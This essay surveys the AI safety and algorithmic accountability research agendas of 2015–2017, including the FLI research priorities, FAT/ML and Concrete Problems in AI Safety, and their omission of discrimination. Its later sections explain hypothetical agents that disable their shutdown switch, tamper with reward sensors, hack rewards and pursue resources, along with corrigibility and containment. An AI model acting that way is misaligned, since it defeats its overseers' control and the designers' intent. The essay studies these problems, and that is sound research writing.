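# The founding agenda documents of AI safety and algorithmic accountability, 2015–2017, and the problems they included and excluded

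## The two research communities and their vocabulary in 2014–2016

AI safety and algorithmic accountability are two fields of research on the harm that computer systems can do. Researchers in AI safety study how to build artificial intelligence that does what its designers and users intend, including systems far more capable than any that yet exist. Researchers in algorithmic accountability study software that makes or informs decisions about people. They hold that those who build or use an algorithm have a duty to report, explain and justify its decisions and to repair the harm it does. Both fields were small in 2014. Over the next three years each acquired agenda documents, public texts that tell a research community which problems to work on. Six of them appeared between January 2015 and October 2017:

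- January 2015: the Future of Life Institute, a US non-profit organisation, published an open letter on robust and beneficial AI with an accompanying survey of research priorities by Stuart Russell, Daniel Dewey and Max Tegmark. They wrote mainly for AI researchers.
- June 2016: Dario Amodei, Chris Olah, Jacob Steinhardt, Paul Christiano, John Schulman and Dan Mané published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a paper for machine learning researchers.
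- 2016: Diakopoulos, Friedler and colleagues, in *Principles for Accountable Algorithms and a Social Impact Statement for Algorithms*, addressed developers and product managers. There were thirteen authors, most of them at universities, and the text appeared on the website of the FAT/ML workshop series (Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency in Machine Learning).
- September 2016: AI Now published its first report, after a symposium that Kate Crawford and Meredith Whittaker had chaired in July. The AI Now Institute describes its readers as those engaged in the production, use, governance and assessment of AI in the near term.
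- January 2017: the US Public Policy Council of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the largest society of computing professionals, approved a statement on algorithmic transparency and accountability. According to ACM's *Influential Computing Researchers and Practitioners Announce Steps to Prevent Algorithmic Bias* (2017), a working group of the council began the effort. Its readers were policymakers, institutions and developers. ACM's European committee approved the text in May, and ACM was still commending it to a US standards agency four years later, in *Comments in Response to RFI on NIST Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2021).
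- October 2017: Campolo, Sanfilippo and colleagues (2017), in *AI Now 2017 Report*, directed ten recommendations at public agencies, companies, universities and conferences, among others.

The open letter and *Concrete Problems* belong to AI safety, and the other four documents belong to accountability. The AI Now reports, however, also cover labour and other topics that the word "accountability" does not suggest.

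A young field has few ways to settle what counts as a contribution other than a published list of problems. A doctoral student who wants to work on the harms of AI needs a topic that an adviser will accept. A reviewer has to judge whether a paper answers a question worth asking, and a funder has to name some problems in a call for proposals. A list helps all of them, and a problem missing from it is harder to defend to advisers, reviewers or funders.

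Some agenda documents openly aim to guide research. *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030* (2016), a report from the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence at Stanford, was intended to help researchers and their funders "to set priorities". The report explains that it focuses on life in a typical North American city and therefore leaves out military applications, though it insists that they deserve careful monitoring. This is a stated exclusion, meaning a problem that a document names and says it will not treat. Stated exclusions usually come with a reason, which readers can dispute. When a document never mentions a problem, the omission is harder to interpret, because it may reflect a judgement, a shortage of space or an oversight.

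### The technical terms

ACM adopted a definition of an algorithm as a "self-contained step-by-step set of operations" that a computer carries out. In machine learning, programmers write a procedure that extracts a rule from data, rather than writing all the steps by hand.

In supervised learning, the data consist of examples with the answer attached. Suppose a bank holds 10,000 records of past loans. Each record has some facts about the borrower (call them x) and a label y, which is 1 if the borrower repaid and 0 otherwise. The learning procedure searches for a rule f that turns x into a guess at y, and it favours the rule with the smallest average error over the n records:

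(1/n) Σ loss(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

The loss is a penalty for a wrong guess. The bank then applies f to new applicants, whose behaviour is not yet known. A classifier is a rule that sorts cases into classes, and its training data are the records it is learned from. Faults in those records can pass into the classifier. If the labels record whom managers promoted, the classifier learns to reproduce the managers' decisions, including any prejudice in them.

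Reinforcement learning needs no such answers. The system acts, receives a number called a reward, and adjusts its behaviour so as to collect more. Imagine a warehouse cart that receives a reward of 1 for each parcel it delivers. A common choice is to have it maximise the expected value of

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where rₜ is the reward at step t, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9, a delivery at step 3 is worth about 0.73 and a delivery at step 10 only about 0.35, so haste pays.

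Each formula is an objective function, the quantity that engineers build a learning system to maximise or minimise. In reinforcement learning, people often call this the "reward function", though strictly that term means the rule that assigns each individual reward. The cart's formula covers parcels and time but omits the shelves that the cart might knock over, so training will not teach the cart to avoid them unless a collision also delays a delivery.

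The cart is a simple intelligent agent, a system that perceives its environment and acts in it to reach a goal. The bank's software is an automated decision system, which makes or informs decisions about people. Actual usage is looser than these definitions. In *Data Science Data Governance*, Kroll lists driving a car alongside approving credit, granting visas and assessing the risk that a criminal defendant poses.

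Fairness is the hardest of the terms, because it has several formal meanings that can conflict. Suppose a bank receives loan applications from two groups of 100 people, and 80 people in the first group would repay but only 50 in the second. A classifier that never erred would approve 80 people from the first group and 50 from the second, so the approval rates would differ by 30 percentage points. If the bank instead insisted on equal rates and approved 65 from each group, it would at best refuse 15 people in the first group who would have repaid and lend to 15 in the second who would default. Equal approval rates and correct decisions for every applicant are both reasonable goals, but the bank cannot achieve both in this case. Accountability researchers use "algorithmic discrimination" broadly to mean worse treatment or worse outcomes for a social group that result from an algorithm's decisions,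 whether or not anyone meant to discriminate.

An audit is an examination of a system's behaviour, data or records by someone other than its builder. In a standard design that Kroll describes, the auditor gives the system two similar résumés that appear to come from applicants of different genders or races, and compares the ranks it assigns. The auditor does not need access to the code. Kroll also uses the word for tests that a company's own data scientists run, but an audit's value as a check on the builder comes from the outside examiner.

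### Accountability before the documents

Moritz Hardt and Solon Barocas organised the first FAT/ML workshop, held in Montreal on 12 December 2014 at NIPS (now NeurIPS), a large machine learning conference. Their announcement cited a White House review of big data from earlier that year. The reviewers had warned that decisions based on data could discriminate even when nobody intended it, and had asked for more research. "Our workshop takes up this call," the organisers wrote. They used the review to justify their research programme publicly, although they might well have held the workshop without it.

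They asked machine learning researchers how a classifier can stay accurate while its designers remove discriminatory bias, and what would be a meaningful formal definition of fairness. They also asked whether a classifier can be both expressive and easy to interpret, and whether it will remain accurate once the public knows which signals it relies on. Finally, they asked for practical ways to test whether an existing classifier complies with a policy. These questions all concern classifiers, the typical product of supervised learning, and none concern agents that learn by acting.

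The speakers were computer scientists, lawyers and people who worked with civil rights groups. The mathematician Cathy O'Neil gave a first-hand account in *Fairness, accountability, and transparency in big data models* (2014), a post on her blog, mathbabe. Michael Tschantz presented an audit that he and Anupam Datta had made of Google's advertising. They set up fresh browsers as simulated users who differed only in declared gender, and found that the "men" saw far more advertisements for career coaching connected with jobs paying over $200,000. The experiment could not establish whether Google or the advertisers had produced the difference. It also supports a narrower claim than it first appears to because, as O'Neil pointed out, Google changes its algorithm constantly and advertising budgets come and go, so the same experiment might give a different result an hour later.

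Sorelle Friedler spoke about her work with Carlos Scheidegger and Suresh Venkatasubramanian on removing discrimination from a classifier. Deleting race from the data is not enough, because other attributes, such as postal code, carry much of the same information. The three researchers had developed a precise test for whether that information was gone. They also proposed a repair that ranks people within their own group and gives the classifier only their percentiles. O'Neil observed that this amounts to affirmative action, and considered that a point in its favour. Someone who rejects affirmative action would presumably reject the repair for the same reason, so the mathematics clarified the political disagreement but did not resolve it.

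Ed Felten and Joshua Kroll described a more limited approach, in which an organisation could use encrypted records to prove that it had applied the same algorithm to everyone. Lawyers call this procedural fairness. The records would expose an official who bends a rule for some people but, as O'Neil noted, they would not protect against an unfair rule.

The legal side of the field owed much to Barocas and the lawyer Andrew Selbst, whose article "Big Data's Disparate Impact" circulated in draft from 2014 and appeared in 2016. Disparate impact is a doctrine in US employment law under which a practice can be unlawful because of its unequal effects, whatever the employer intended. Barocas and Selbst described several ways data mining can produce such effects, including prejudiced labels, unrepresentative samples and attributes that stand in for race or sex. They doubted existing law would cover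 many of these cases. Their article gave computer scientists a legal concept close to something they could measure, the difference in outcomes between groups.

Nicholas Diakopoulos came to the subject from journalism. His *Accountability in Algorithmic Decision Making* (2016) divided the decisions that algorithms make into four kinds: prioritising, classifying, associating and filtering. A search engine ranks pages, for example, and a social network filters comments, so his concern extended to what people read as well as to who gets a loan. He stressed that classifiers can make two kinds of error. One system wrongly marked a Boston man's driving licence as fraudulent (a false positive), and he could not work until officials corrected it. An engineer can tune a classifier to make fewer such errors, but it will then miss more real frauds (false negatives). Diakopoulos called the balance between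 the two "an essential value judgment" by the designer.

He wanted facts about algorithms disclosed, such as who is responsible for them, what data they use, and how often they make mistakes. He did not think this usually required publishing source code, since car makers disclose crash-test results without disclosing how they engineered the car. He also did not expect companies to volunteer facts that would embarrass them. For those cases he looked to regulation and to what he called "algorithmic accountability reporting", in which journalists sample a system's inputs and outputs to find out how it behaves. He had tried this himself on Uber's surge pricing, using a month of price data from Washington, D.C.

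### Safety before the documents

The safety community's starting point was earlier. In 2008 Eric Horvitz, then president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), set up a panel on the long-term future of AI. AAAI asked the panel to consider, among other things, the prospect of computers reaching or surpassing "human-level" abilities. AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* names 25 participants, nearly all of them established AI researchers. They conferred by email and telephone for several months, then met in February 2009 at Asilomar in California, where molecular biologists had debated the risks of recombinant DNA in 1975.

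The panel divided its work among three groups. The one that has mattered most to later AI safety dealt with "pace, concerns, control", and much of its discussion concerned an idea from the statistician I. J. Good. According to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Good proposed in 1965 that a sufficiently capable machine could improve itself, that the improved machine would find further improvements, and that this process would leave human abilities far behind. He called this an "intelligence explosion". Horvitz and Selman (2009) reported in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* "overall skepticism" about such an explosion and about any large-scale loss of control. The group also suggested outreach to explain to the public why scientists were comfortable.

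The panel's recommendations were less dismissive than its forecast. The panelists agreed that more research would be valuable on how to understand and verify the range of behaviour of complex systems, to minimise unexpected outcomes. A researcher could do this work without believing in an "intelligence explosion". Some panelists also wanted a better definition of that term, since technical work might show how likely such an explosion was.

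The other two groups discussed topics close to those FAT/ML later took up. One favoured research on privacy and on systems that can explain their reasoning to people. The other considered who is liable when an autonomous system makes a serious mistake, and expected such systems to advise on medical treatment or the targeting of weapons. The short 2009 report thus covered both loss of control and the explanation of decisions, but it did not mention discrimination.

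Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, took a much graver view in *Superintelligence* (2014). He argued that a highly intelligent machine could have almost any final goal, including a worthless one, and that most goals would give it reason to acquire resources and to prevent people from switching it off. On this view, safety depends largely on the choice of goal, and people have to solve that problem before they build the machine. The argument is philosophical and rests on no experiment, but it connected the old worry about runaway machines with the objective function, which machine learning researchers write down every day.

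Some leading AI researchers remained sceptical about the dangers of AI. In September 2016 the panel of the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence found no cause for concern that AI was an imminent threat to humankind. Five of its seventeen members had also served on the AAAI panel. Anyone who wanted mainstream researchers to work on safety in these years had to offer them problems that a sceptic could accept. In January 2015, Russell, Dewey and Tegmark cited the AAAI panel in their research priorities as an earlier project with the same motive.

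## The 2015 open letter and its research priorities

Two texts with the same title appeared in January 2015. The shorter is a four-paragraph open letter, the Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015). The signatories say that AI research is progressing steadily, that its benefits could be huge, and that the field has so far worked mostly on techniques that are "neutral with respect to purpose". Their one recommendation is "expanded research aimed at ensuring that increasingly capable AI systems are robust and beneficial", by which they mean that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". The letter does not use the words "risk", "danger" or "safety", and its only term for harm is "potential pitfalls".

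A longer paper on research priorities, by Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2015), was attached to the letter as a source of examples. *AI Magazine*, which AAAI publishes, printed the two separately at the end of 2015. The letter appeared on pages 3 and 4 under the names of Russell, Dietterich, Horvitz and seven colleagues (2015), and the paper appeared on pages 105 to 114.

In the online copy of the paper, Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016) write that over 8,000 people signed the letter "in support of the research priorities outlined here". Signing the letter commits a person to less than that. Someone could sign it because they believe that research on beneficial AI is important and that useful projects exist, and still think half the entries in the paper are not worth pursuing.

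### Drafting and signatures

The Future of Life Institute held a conference in San Juan, Puerto Rico, from 2 to 5 January 2015. According to the institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015), the organisers wanted people who build AI to meet experts in economics, law and ethics, and to identify promising research directions. They kept the press out and promised that nobody would share a participant's statements without permission. CRASSH, a humanities research centre at Cambridge, named the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) as co-organiser and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, as the funder.

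Drafting of the priorities probably began before the conference, although CRASSH also described them as a result of it. A participant wrote on the website of the Future of Humanity Institute (2015), a research centre at Oxford, about signing a letter "circulated at the conference". Since the letter refers to an attached list, a draft of the list must have existed by then or been nearly complete. The text kept changing after the launch. The version by Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2015), *Research priorities for robust and beneficial artificial intelligence*, is dated 23 January, and the three revised it again for the magazine. The discussions in San Juan were private, so outsiders cannot tell which entries the participants added.

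The acknowledgements give a better idea of who influenced the list. János Kramár and Richard Mallah had major input into the first draft, and the magazine version names eighteen other people who gave feedback. Most were AI researchers, including Eric Horvitz and Bart Selman, who had chaired the AAAI panel of 2008–09. Others included the economist Erik Brynjolfsson, the law scholar Ryan Calo, Luke Muehlhauser of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Heather Roff, who had written on the ethics of autonomous weapons. The entries closely follow the contributors' expertise, with Brynjolfsson's work supporting the entry on jobs, Calo's the one on liability, and Roff's the one on weapons.

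None of the people named above as organisers or speakers at the first FAT/ML workshop is among the eighteen. Their absence may help explain the paper's contents, but the drafters may instead have consulted experts on topics they already thought important.

Galef (2015) announced the letter for the institute on 11 January in *AI Leaders Sign Open Letter*. CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015) reported over 70 signatories the same day, and the press report *Scientists urge artificial intelligence safety focus* (2015) reported hundreds by 12 January. The institute's page later gave the total as over 8,000, beside a counter that now stands at 11,251.

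The early signatories came from groups that did not usually sign things together. All three founders of the AI company DeepMind signed, as did Geoffrey Hinton, Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio, the best-known researchers in deep learning. So did Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had warned for years about superintelligent machines, and celebrities such as Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk. Jacob Steinhardt and Paul Christiano, then graduate students, also signed and later co-wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. The letter's mild wording presumably made this range possible, since people could sign without agreeing that AI might escape human control.

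### The economy and the law

Russell and colleagues divide their priorities into short-term and long-term parts. The short-term part begins with the economy. They ask which jobs machines will take over, in what order, and how this will affect the wages of less skilled workers, creative professionals and information workers. They also ask which policies would help, from apprenticeships and tax changes to a basic income. Money alone may not be enough, because unemployment is associated with unhappiness and isolation. They note that aristocrats in antiquity and many citizens of present-day Qatar have not needed to work, and ask what determines whether such populations flourish. They suspect that GDP per capita may be a poor guide to policy in a heavily automated economy.

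The part on law and ethics covers liability, machine ethics, autonomous weapons, privacy and professional ethics. Liability is a problem because the benefits and harms of a safer technology fall on different people. If self-driving cars halved the roughly 40,000 annual traffic deaths in the United States, Russell and colleagues write, car makers might receive "not 20,000 thank-you notes, but 20,000 lawsuits". The families of those who still died could sue the car makers, but the people saved would not know who they were. If only the deaths counted in law, liability could delay a technology that saves lives.

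Under machine ethics, Russell and colleagues ask how an autonomous vehicle should weigh a small probability of injuring someone against a near-certain material cost. Any rule for such cases implicitly puts a price on injury. Suppose a car can avoid a 1 in 10,000 chance of injuring a pedestrian only by doing $5,000 of damage to itself. A programmer who makes the car accept the damage has valued avoiding one injury at $50 million or more. Russell and colleagues also ask whether national standards should govern such trade-offs and how experts should involve the public.

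The weapons entry begins with whether lethal autonomous weapons can comply with humanitarian law. If governments want to ban these weapons, they will need a definition of autonomy precise enough to enforce. If they permit them, someone has to fit the weapons into a chain of command. In their January 2015 version, Russell, Dewey and Tegmark wanted responsibility and liability to "be distributed", but in the magazine version later that year they wanted both to "remain associated with specific human actors". The later wording is close to what accountability researchers ask of all algorithms, but it applies only to weapons.

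The privacy entry is about how the ability of AI systems to interpret data from surveillance cameras, phone lines and emails should interact with the right to privacy. The last entry is about what role computer scientists should play in the law and ethics of AI. All five entries are lists of questions with references, with no proposed answers.

### Verification, validity, security and control

The rest of the short-term part is computer science, and here the authors go into more detail. They sort the ways in which a system can fail into four areas of research, with a builder's question for three of them:

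- **Verification** means proving that a system has certain formal properties. ("Did I build the system right?")
- **Validity** means ensuring that a system which meets its formal requirements does not behave in unwanted ways. ("Did I build the right system?")
- **Security** means preventing deliberate manipulation by unauthorised parties.
- **Control** means enabling people to exercise meaningful control once the system is running. ("OK, I built the system wrong; can I fix it?")

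Verification had made real progress in ordinary software. Engineers had mathematically checked the whole seL4 kernel, the core of an operating system, against a formal specification, which gave a strong guarantee against crashes. They could do this because they knew exactly what machine the program would run on, whereas the designer of a robot knows its environment only in part.

Learning makes proof harder still. The available theorems usually promise that, with probability at least 1 − δ, a learned rule will err on no more than a fraction ε of new cases. In the simplest textbook setting the procedure chooses from a finite set H of rules, one of which is perfect, and it needs about

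n = (1/ε)(ln |H| + ln(1/δ))

examples. For a rule with a million yes-or-no settings, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, this comes to some 69 million examples. The theorem also assumes that new cases come from the same source as the old ones. Russell and colleagues call such settings "somewhat unrealistic" and the sample sizes "prohibitively large".

A proof about an agent has the form "if the environment satisfies assumptions φ, then the behaviour satisfies requirements ψ". Validity concerns what can go wrong even though the proof is correct. In the simplest case, φ is false and the system violates ψ. For example, a car proved to stop in time on a dry road may not do so in the rain. Less obviously, the system can cause harm by satisfying ψ when φ is false. A car might be required to stay between the painted lines, on the assumption that they mark a safe path. If roadworks have left a trench between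 the lines and nobody has repainted them, the car will drive into the trench while meeting its requirement.

The requirement itself can also be wrong. "Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence" uses an example from the textbook by Russell and Peter Norvig, in which someone asks a robot vacuum cleaner to clean up as much dirt as possible. The robot can empty its container, so it can dump the dirt on the floor and clean it up again. If the floor holds 10 grams of dirt, a robot that cleans once and stops collects 10 grams, while one that keeps dumping and cleaning collects 1,000 grams in a hundred rounds. An engineer could correctly prove that the second robot does better by the stated requirement. The remedy is to base the requirement on how clean the floor is, so that the robot gains nothing by dumping dirt.

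A vacuum cleaner's owner would notice the mistake within minutes, but Russell and colleagues doubt that any proof could catch such errors in general. To show that satisfying ψ makes an agent beneficial, an engineer would need a separate formal definition of "beneficial", and none exists. People therefore have to decide what "good behavior" means in each application, which is an ethical question. Russell and colleagues add that engineering limits the answers, because a car in an emergency cannot use an ethical standard that takes too long to compute.

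In its security section, "Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence" predicts that attackers will both target AI systems and use AI themselves. Better-verified software would remove some vulnerabilities, but a proof protects only against attacks that its assumptions cover. The paper also suggests using machine learning to detect intrusions and analyse malware.

"Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence" uses vehicles and weapons as its main examples of control. A driver who has been reading for an hour may have to take over within seconds, so the hand-over between automated navigation and a person needs careful design. The paper also calls for research on how to divide tasks within teams of people and computers, so that human judgment goes to the decisions where it is most valuable. In these passages, the person exercising control is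 a driver, operator or commander, and there is no discussion of how someone affected by a system's decision might challenge it.

### The long-term priorities

In the long-term part, Russell and colleagues discuss some researchers' aim of building systems that learn with human-like breadth and outperform people at most cognitive tasks. They argue that further research is worth doing now unless the chance of building such systems fairly soon is too small to matter. They do not estimate the probability, but say that few researchers would confidently call it negligible, given how badly experts have predicted technology before. In 1933, for example, the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed nuclear energy as "moonshine" less than 24 hours before Leo Szilard conceived of the nuclear chain reaction. Russell and colleagues compare a modest investment in research to home insurance, which people buy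 although their house will probably never burn down.

The historical examples are selective. They include only sceptics who turned out to be wrong, although many optimists about AI were wrong too. But the argument depends very little on these examples, because even a small probability of a large enough loss justifies some spending. That does not settle how much to spend, and the insurance analogy does not help choose between research on a possible future system and research on one that is already turning down loan applications.

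Russell and colleagues then go through the same four headings again. The new problem under verification is how to verify a system that modifies or improves itself, perhaps many times. Kurt Gödel proved that a consistent formal system strong enough to express arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency, so an AI that designs a successor with the same rules of reasoning cannot establish in the obvious way that the successor's proofs are reliable. Russell and colleagues say it is not yet clear whether researchers can get around this.

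For powerful systems, validity becomes the problem of "aligning" their values with those of people. Writing those values down looks hopeless to the authors. Even translating a body of law literally into a utility function is far beyond current techniques, and the result would work badly anyway, because legislators count on people to interpret the law case by case. In reinforcement learning, a capable agent may find that the easiest way to get a high reward is to interfere with whatever measures it. The robot vacuum exploited a badly chosen requirement, but a more sophisticated robot could tamper with its own dirt sensor, which a better requirement would not prevent.

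Alternatively, the system could learn what people want. In inverse reinforcement learning, it observes someone's behaviour and searches for a reward function that would make that behaviour sensible. If a commuter regularly takes a slow train with empty seats over a fast crowded one, the system infers that she values a seat more than the lost minutes. The method depends on an assumption about how rational people are. A system that took every action as evidence of a preference would conclude that a smoker who is struggling to quit wants to keep smoking. Russell and colleagues note that other models of human thinking could replace this assumption, and they regard the approach as promising but unproven.

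"Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence" proposes containment for long-term security. If nobody has solved validity and control, it may be wise to keep a system in a "container" that limits its effect on the world, and to defend against attacks from inside as well as outside. The paper concedes that general containment may prove too difficult, in which case engineers might have to design each system and its container together.

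Under the heading of control, the authors raise the issue that people most often associate with this community. Like Bostrom, they expect a system that pursues a task to prevent people from switching it off. Suppose the warehouse cart from the previous section delivers one parcel at every step and receives a reward of 1 each time. With γ = 0.9, an endless run is worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. If the staff switch the cart off after three deliveries, it collects only 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71. If the cart can disable the switch, training will favour doing so, because that raises the total discounted reward by 7.29.

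Russell and colleagues call a system without this tendency "corrigible", following earlier work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and consider the topic tractable. One approach is to change the utility function so that shutdown gives the cart the 7.29 it would otherwise lose. The cart would then gain nothing by disabling the switch, but it would also have no reason to keep the switch working.

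They also follow Bostrom on the pursuit of resources, which they take to include information, safety from disruption and freedom of action. They suggest goals of limited scope as a remedy, and also propose research on steep discounting of future rewards. The cart shows why discounting might help. With γ = 0.5, an endless run is worth 2 and three deliveries are worth 1.75, so disabling the switch gains only 0.25, which a small penalty would cancel. However, an agent that discounts this steeply hardly plans ahead.

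"Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence" discusses the intelligence explosion last and most cautiously. It makes almost no claim of its own on the subject, and instead quotes the AAAI panel's sceptical verdict and the founding document of Stanford's One Hundred Year Study, which listed loss of control as a subject for research. A reader who thought the idea absurd could still accept nearly everything else in the paper, and this was probably deliberate. Some people still called the agenda "anti-AI", and Russell and colleagues added a reply to them in the magazine version.

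### Discrimination, and the warning that the list is incomplete

The paper has entries on privacy, liability and autonomous weapons, but none on biased decisions by algorithms. It never uses the words "bias" or "discrimination", and it never discusses software that treats people worse because of their race or sex.

*Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* comes closest to the concerns of the FAT/ML organisers in one sentence on forecasting the labour market. It says that automation may concentrate income in fewer hands, that "the resulting disparity may fall disproportionately along lines of race, class, and gender", and that research anticipating these effects could be useful. The harm in this passage comes from machines replacing workers. If shops replace their cashiers and most cashiers are women, women lose income even though no algorithm has assessed them.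 The FAT/ML organisers were concerned with classifiers that do assess people, such as one that ranks job applicants. A basic income would partly compensate the cashiers but would not change how the classifier ranks applicants.

Other entries come close to the subject without addressing it. Finance and insurance appear as markets that AI could disrupt by predicting human behaviour, yet lenders use such predictions to decide who gets a loan, and insurers use them to decide what each customer pays. The distinction between φ and ψ would have suited these cases. For the classifier that learns from managers' promotion decisions, ψ is the requirement that it reproduce those decisions, and φ is the assumption that the managers promoted on merit. If the managers were prejudiced, φ is false, and the classifier does harm by satisfying ψ. Russell and colleagues had the concepts they needed to describe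 this problem, so their choice of concepts cannot explain why it is missing.

The first FAT/ML workshop had met three weeks before the San Juan conference, so the subject was not obscure either, though busy researchers could easily have missed one workshop.

The authors say at the outset that their examples "should by no means be construed as an exhaustive list", and they repeat this in the part on economics. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark's January version repeats it again in the conclusion. Because of this warning, the omission of discrimination can't be taken as evidence that the authors considered it and judged it unimportant, and the paper contains no other evidence that they did. They also never state that they are excluding it.

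A weaker inference is still possible, because people choose examples that seem typical or pressing to them. If any of the roughly twenty contributors suggested discriminatory decisions by algorithms, the suggestion did not reach the final text. The paper's short length is a less likely explanation for the omission given the institute's longer companion document, *A survey of research questions for robust and beneficial AI*. That document has 27 pages before the references and includes questions about price deflation, brain emulation and the use of algebraic topology to compare ethical rules. It repeats the sentence on race, class and gender, and mentions fairness once, in a list of ethical values with compassion, generosity and mercy. It also includes questions about which human values an AI should preserve, given how much people disagree, and who should decide, but none about discriminatory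 decisions by algorithms.

The survey's contributors copied much of the shorter paper, and many of the same people worked on both, so the survey is not independent evidence. It does show that lack of space was not the only reason for the omission. The contributors were also franker about the gaps, admitting that "some important ones are missing" and inviting applicants for the institute's grants to propose topics the contributors had not thought of. A researcher already working on biased classifiers could have accepted that invitation, but a student reading the two documents to find out what problems AI posed would not have learned that biased classifiers were among them.

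## Concrete Problems in AI Safety (2016)

Seventeen months after the open letter, six machine learning researchers published a much narrower agenda, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016). It described five technical problems, each with experiments that a researcher could begin at once, and left aside law, jobs and weapons. Amodei, Olah and Mané worked at Google Brain, Schulman at OpenAI, Steinhardt at Stanford and Christiano at Berkeley.

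### The definition of an accident

The paper is about accidents, which the abstract defines as "unintended and harmful behavior" that can result when people design a real AI system poorly. According to the introduction, poor design includes choosing the wrong objective function, being careless about the learning process, or making other mistakes in implementing machine learning. The overview defines an accident more loosely, as a situation in which a designer had a task in mind, perhaps only informally, and the system built for it "produced harmful and unexpected results".

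The abstract's and overview's wordings for an accident usually cover the same cases, but not always. A company that tests self-driving cars on public roads does not intend a crash, but should expect one if it runs enough cars for long enough. If the design was poor, the crash is an accident by the abstract's wording, but arguably not by the overview's, because the company should have expected it. Under both wordings, harm that the designer intended is not an accident, so it is outside the paper's subject. Whether that subject includes discriminatory classifiers is a separate dispute.

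Amodei and colleagues sort accidents by where the process went wrong. Negative side effects and reward hacking arise when the designer specifies the wrong objective, so that the system would do harm even with perfect learning and unlimited data. Scalable oversight is a problem when the designer knows the right objective, or can at least recognise good behaviour, but frequent evaluation is impractical and the system extrapolates badly from the few evaluations it gets. Safe exploration and robustness to distributional shift concern systems that have the correct objective but learn badly because their data are poor or their model is too simple.

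An engineer can use this as a rough test. The objective was probably fine if more data and training would remove the harm, but not if they would make the system better at causing it.

### The box and the vase

Amodei and colleagues illustrate the five problems with a fictional office-cleaning robot. They explain negative side effects with the simple task of moving a box across a room when a vase of water is in the way.

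Suppose the robot receives a reward of 1 when the box arrives. The direct route takes four steps and breaks the vase, and the detour takes six. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, the reward is worth 0.9⁴ = 0.66 by the direct route and 0.9⁶ = 0.53 by the detour, so training will favour breaking the vase. Because the reward doesn't depend on the vase, even a tiny gain in speed is enough to favour the route that breaks it.

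A penalty for breaking the vase would not stop the robot from short-circuiting a socket or damaging a wall, and nobody can list every such possibility in advance. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" therefore looks for a general penalty that would carry over between tasks, since knocking over furniture is bad whether a robot is cleaning or painting.

The simplest candidate is a penalty on change. Let s₀ be the state of the room at the start and sᵢ its state at step i, and let d(sᵢ, s₀) be some measure of the distance between them. The robot then maximises its reward minus λd, where λ is a number that sets how much change costs. Suppose d counts the objects that are no longer as they were, and the designer charges the penalty once, at the end. The three options are then worth:

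- direct route, box moved and vase broken: 0.66 − 2λ
- detour, only the box moved: 0.53 − λ
- doing nothing: 0

Any λ between about 0.13 and 0.53 makes the detour the best choice. With a smaller λ the robot still breaks the vase, and with a larger one it leaves the box where it is.

This works as long as nothing else happens in the room. If an employee comes in and puts her laptop on the desk, the distance d rises by 1 although the robot did nothing. The robot can recover the loss by taking the laptop away, or avoid it by keeping her out. The formula doesn't account for who caused a change, so a robot that maximises it will resist all change, including other people's activities and natural processes such as the growth of a plant.

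Amodei and colleagues call this approach "very naive" and propose a better one. The designer penalises the difference between the future state of the room under the robot's actual policy and its future state under π_null, a policy under which the robot acts passively, for instance by standing still. The robot is still penalised for the broken vase, which would be intact under π_null, but not for the laptop, which is on the desk under both policies.

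The comparison helps only partly, because acting passively is hard to define. If the robot is carrying a heavy box and its motors suddenly stop, it may drop the box on someone's foot. A comparison that starts at that moment includes the injured foot in its baseline, so a robot that drops the box gets no penalty. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" suggests instead starting with a policy known to be safe but inefficient, using it as the baseline, and improving on it. This is sensible, but it requires already having such a policy.

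The result also depends on how the designer describes the room. A spinning fan counts as constantly changing if the description records the angle of its blades, but as unchanging if it records only that the fan is on.

Another difficulty is that the penalty also applies to welcome changes, because it measures the distance between two states of the room and not whether anyone likes the difference. If a cat is about to push the vase off a shelf and the robot catches the vase, the room differs from the one in which the robot stood still, so the robot is penalized for saving it. Amodei and colleagues don't use this example, but they write that avoiding side effects is a proxy for avoiding harm to other people's interests, and that a side effect everyone likes is no problem.

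"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" also considers limiting the robot's influence, so that it would not bring a bucket of water into a room full of electronics even if it had no plan to use the water. An existing measure of influence, empowerment, is roughly how much information an agent's possible actions carry about the future state of its environment. But a button that cuts the power to a million homes counts for only one bit, because the agent either presses it or does not. An agent also has maximum empowerment if someone nearby is writing down everything it does, even if it has little other effect. Penalizing empowerment could even lead a robot to destroy the vase to remove the option of breaking it later. The paper points out all three faults and leaves a better measure to future research.

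### Reward hacking, oversight, exploration and shift

In reward hacking, the system maximises its formal objective in an easy way that defeats the designer's purpose. If the cleaning robot receives a reward for seeing no messes, it can close its eyes. If it receives a reward for each mess it cleans, it can make more messes, like the vacuum cleaner in Russell and Norvig's textbook. In a real example from the paper, researchers used a genetic algorithm to design a circuit that would keep time, and it produced a radio that picked up the regular signals of a nearby PC.

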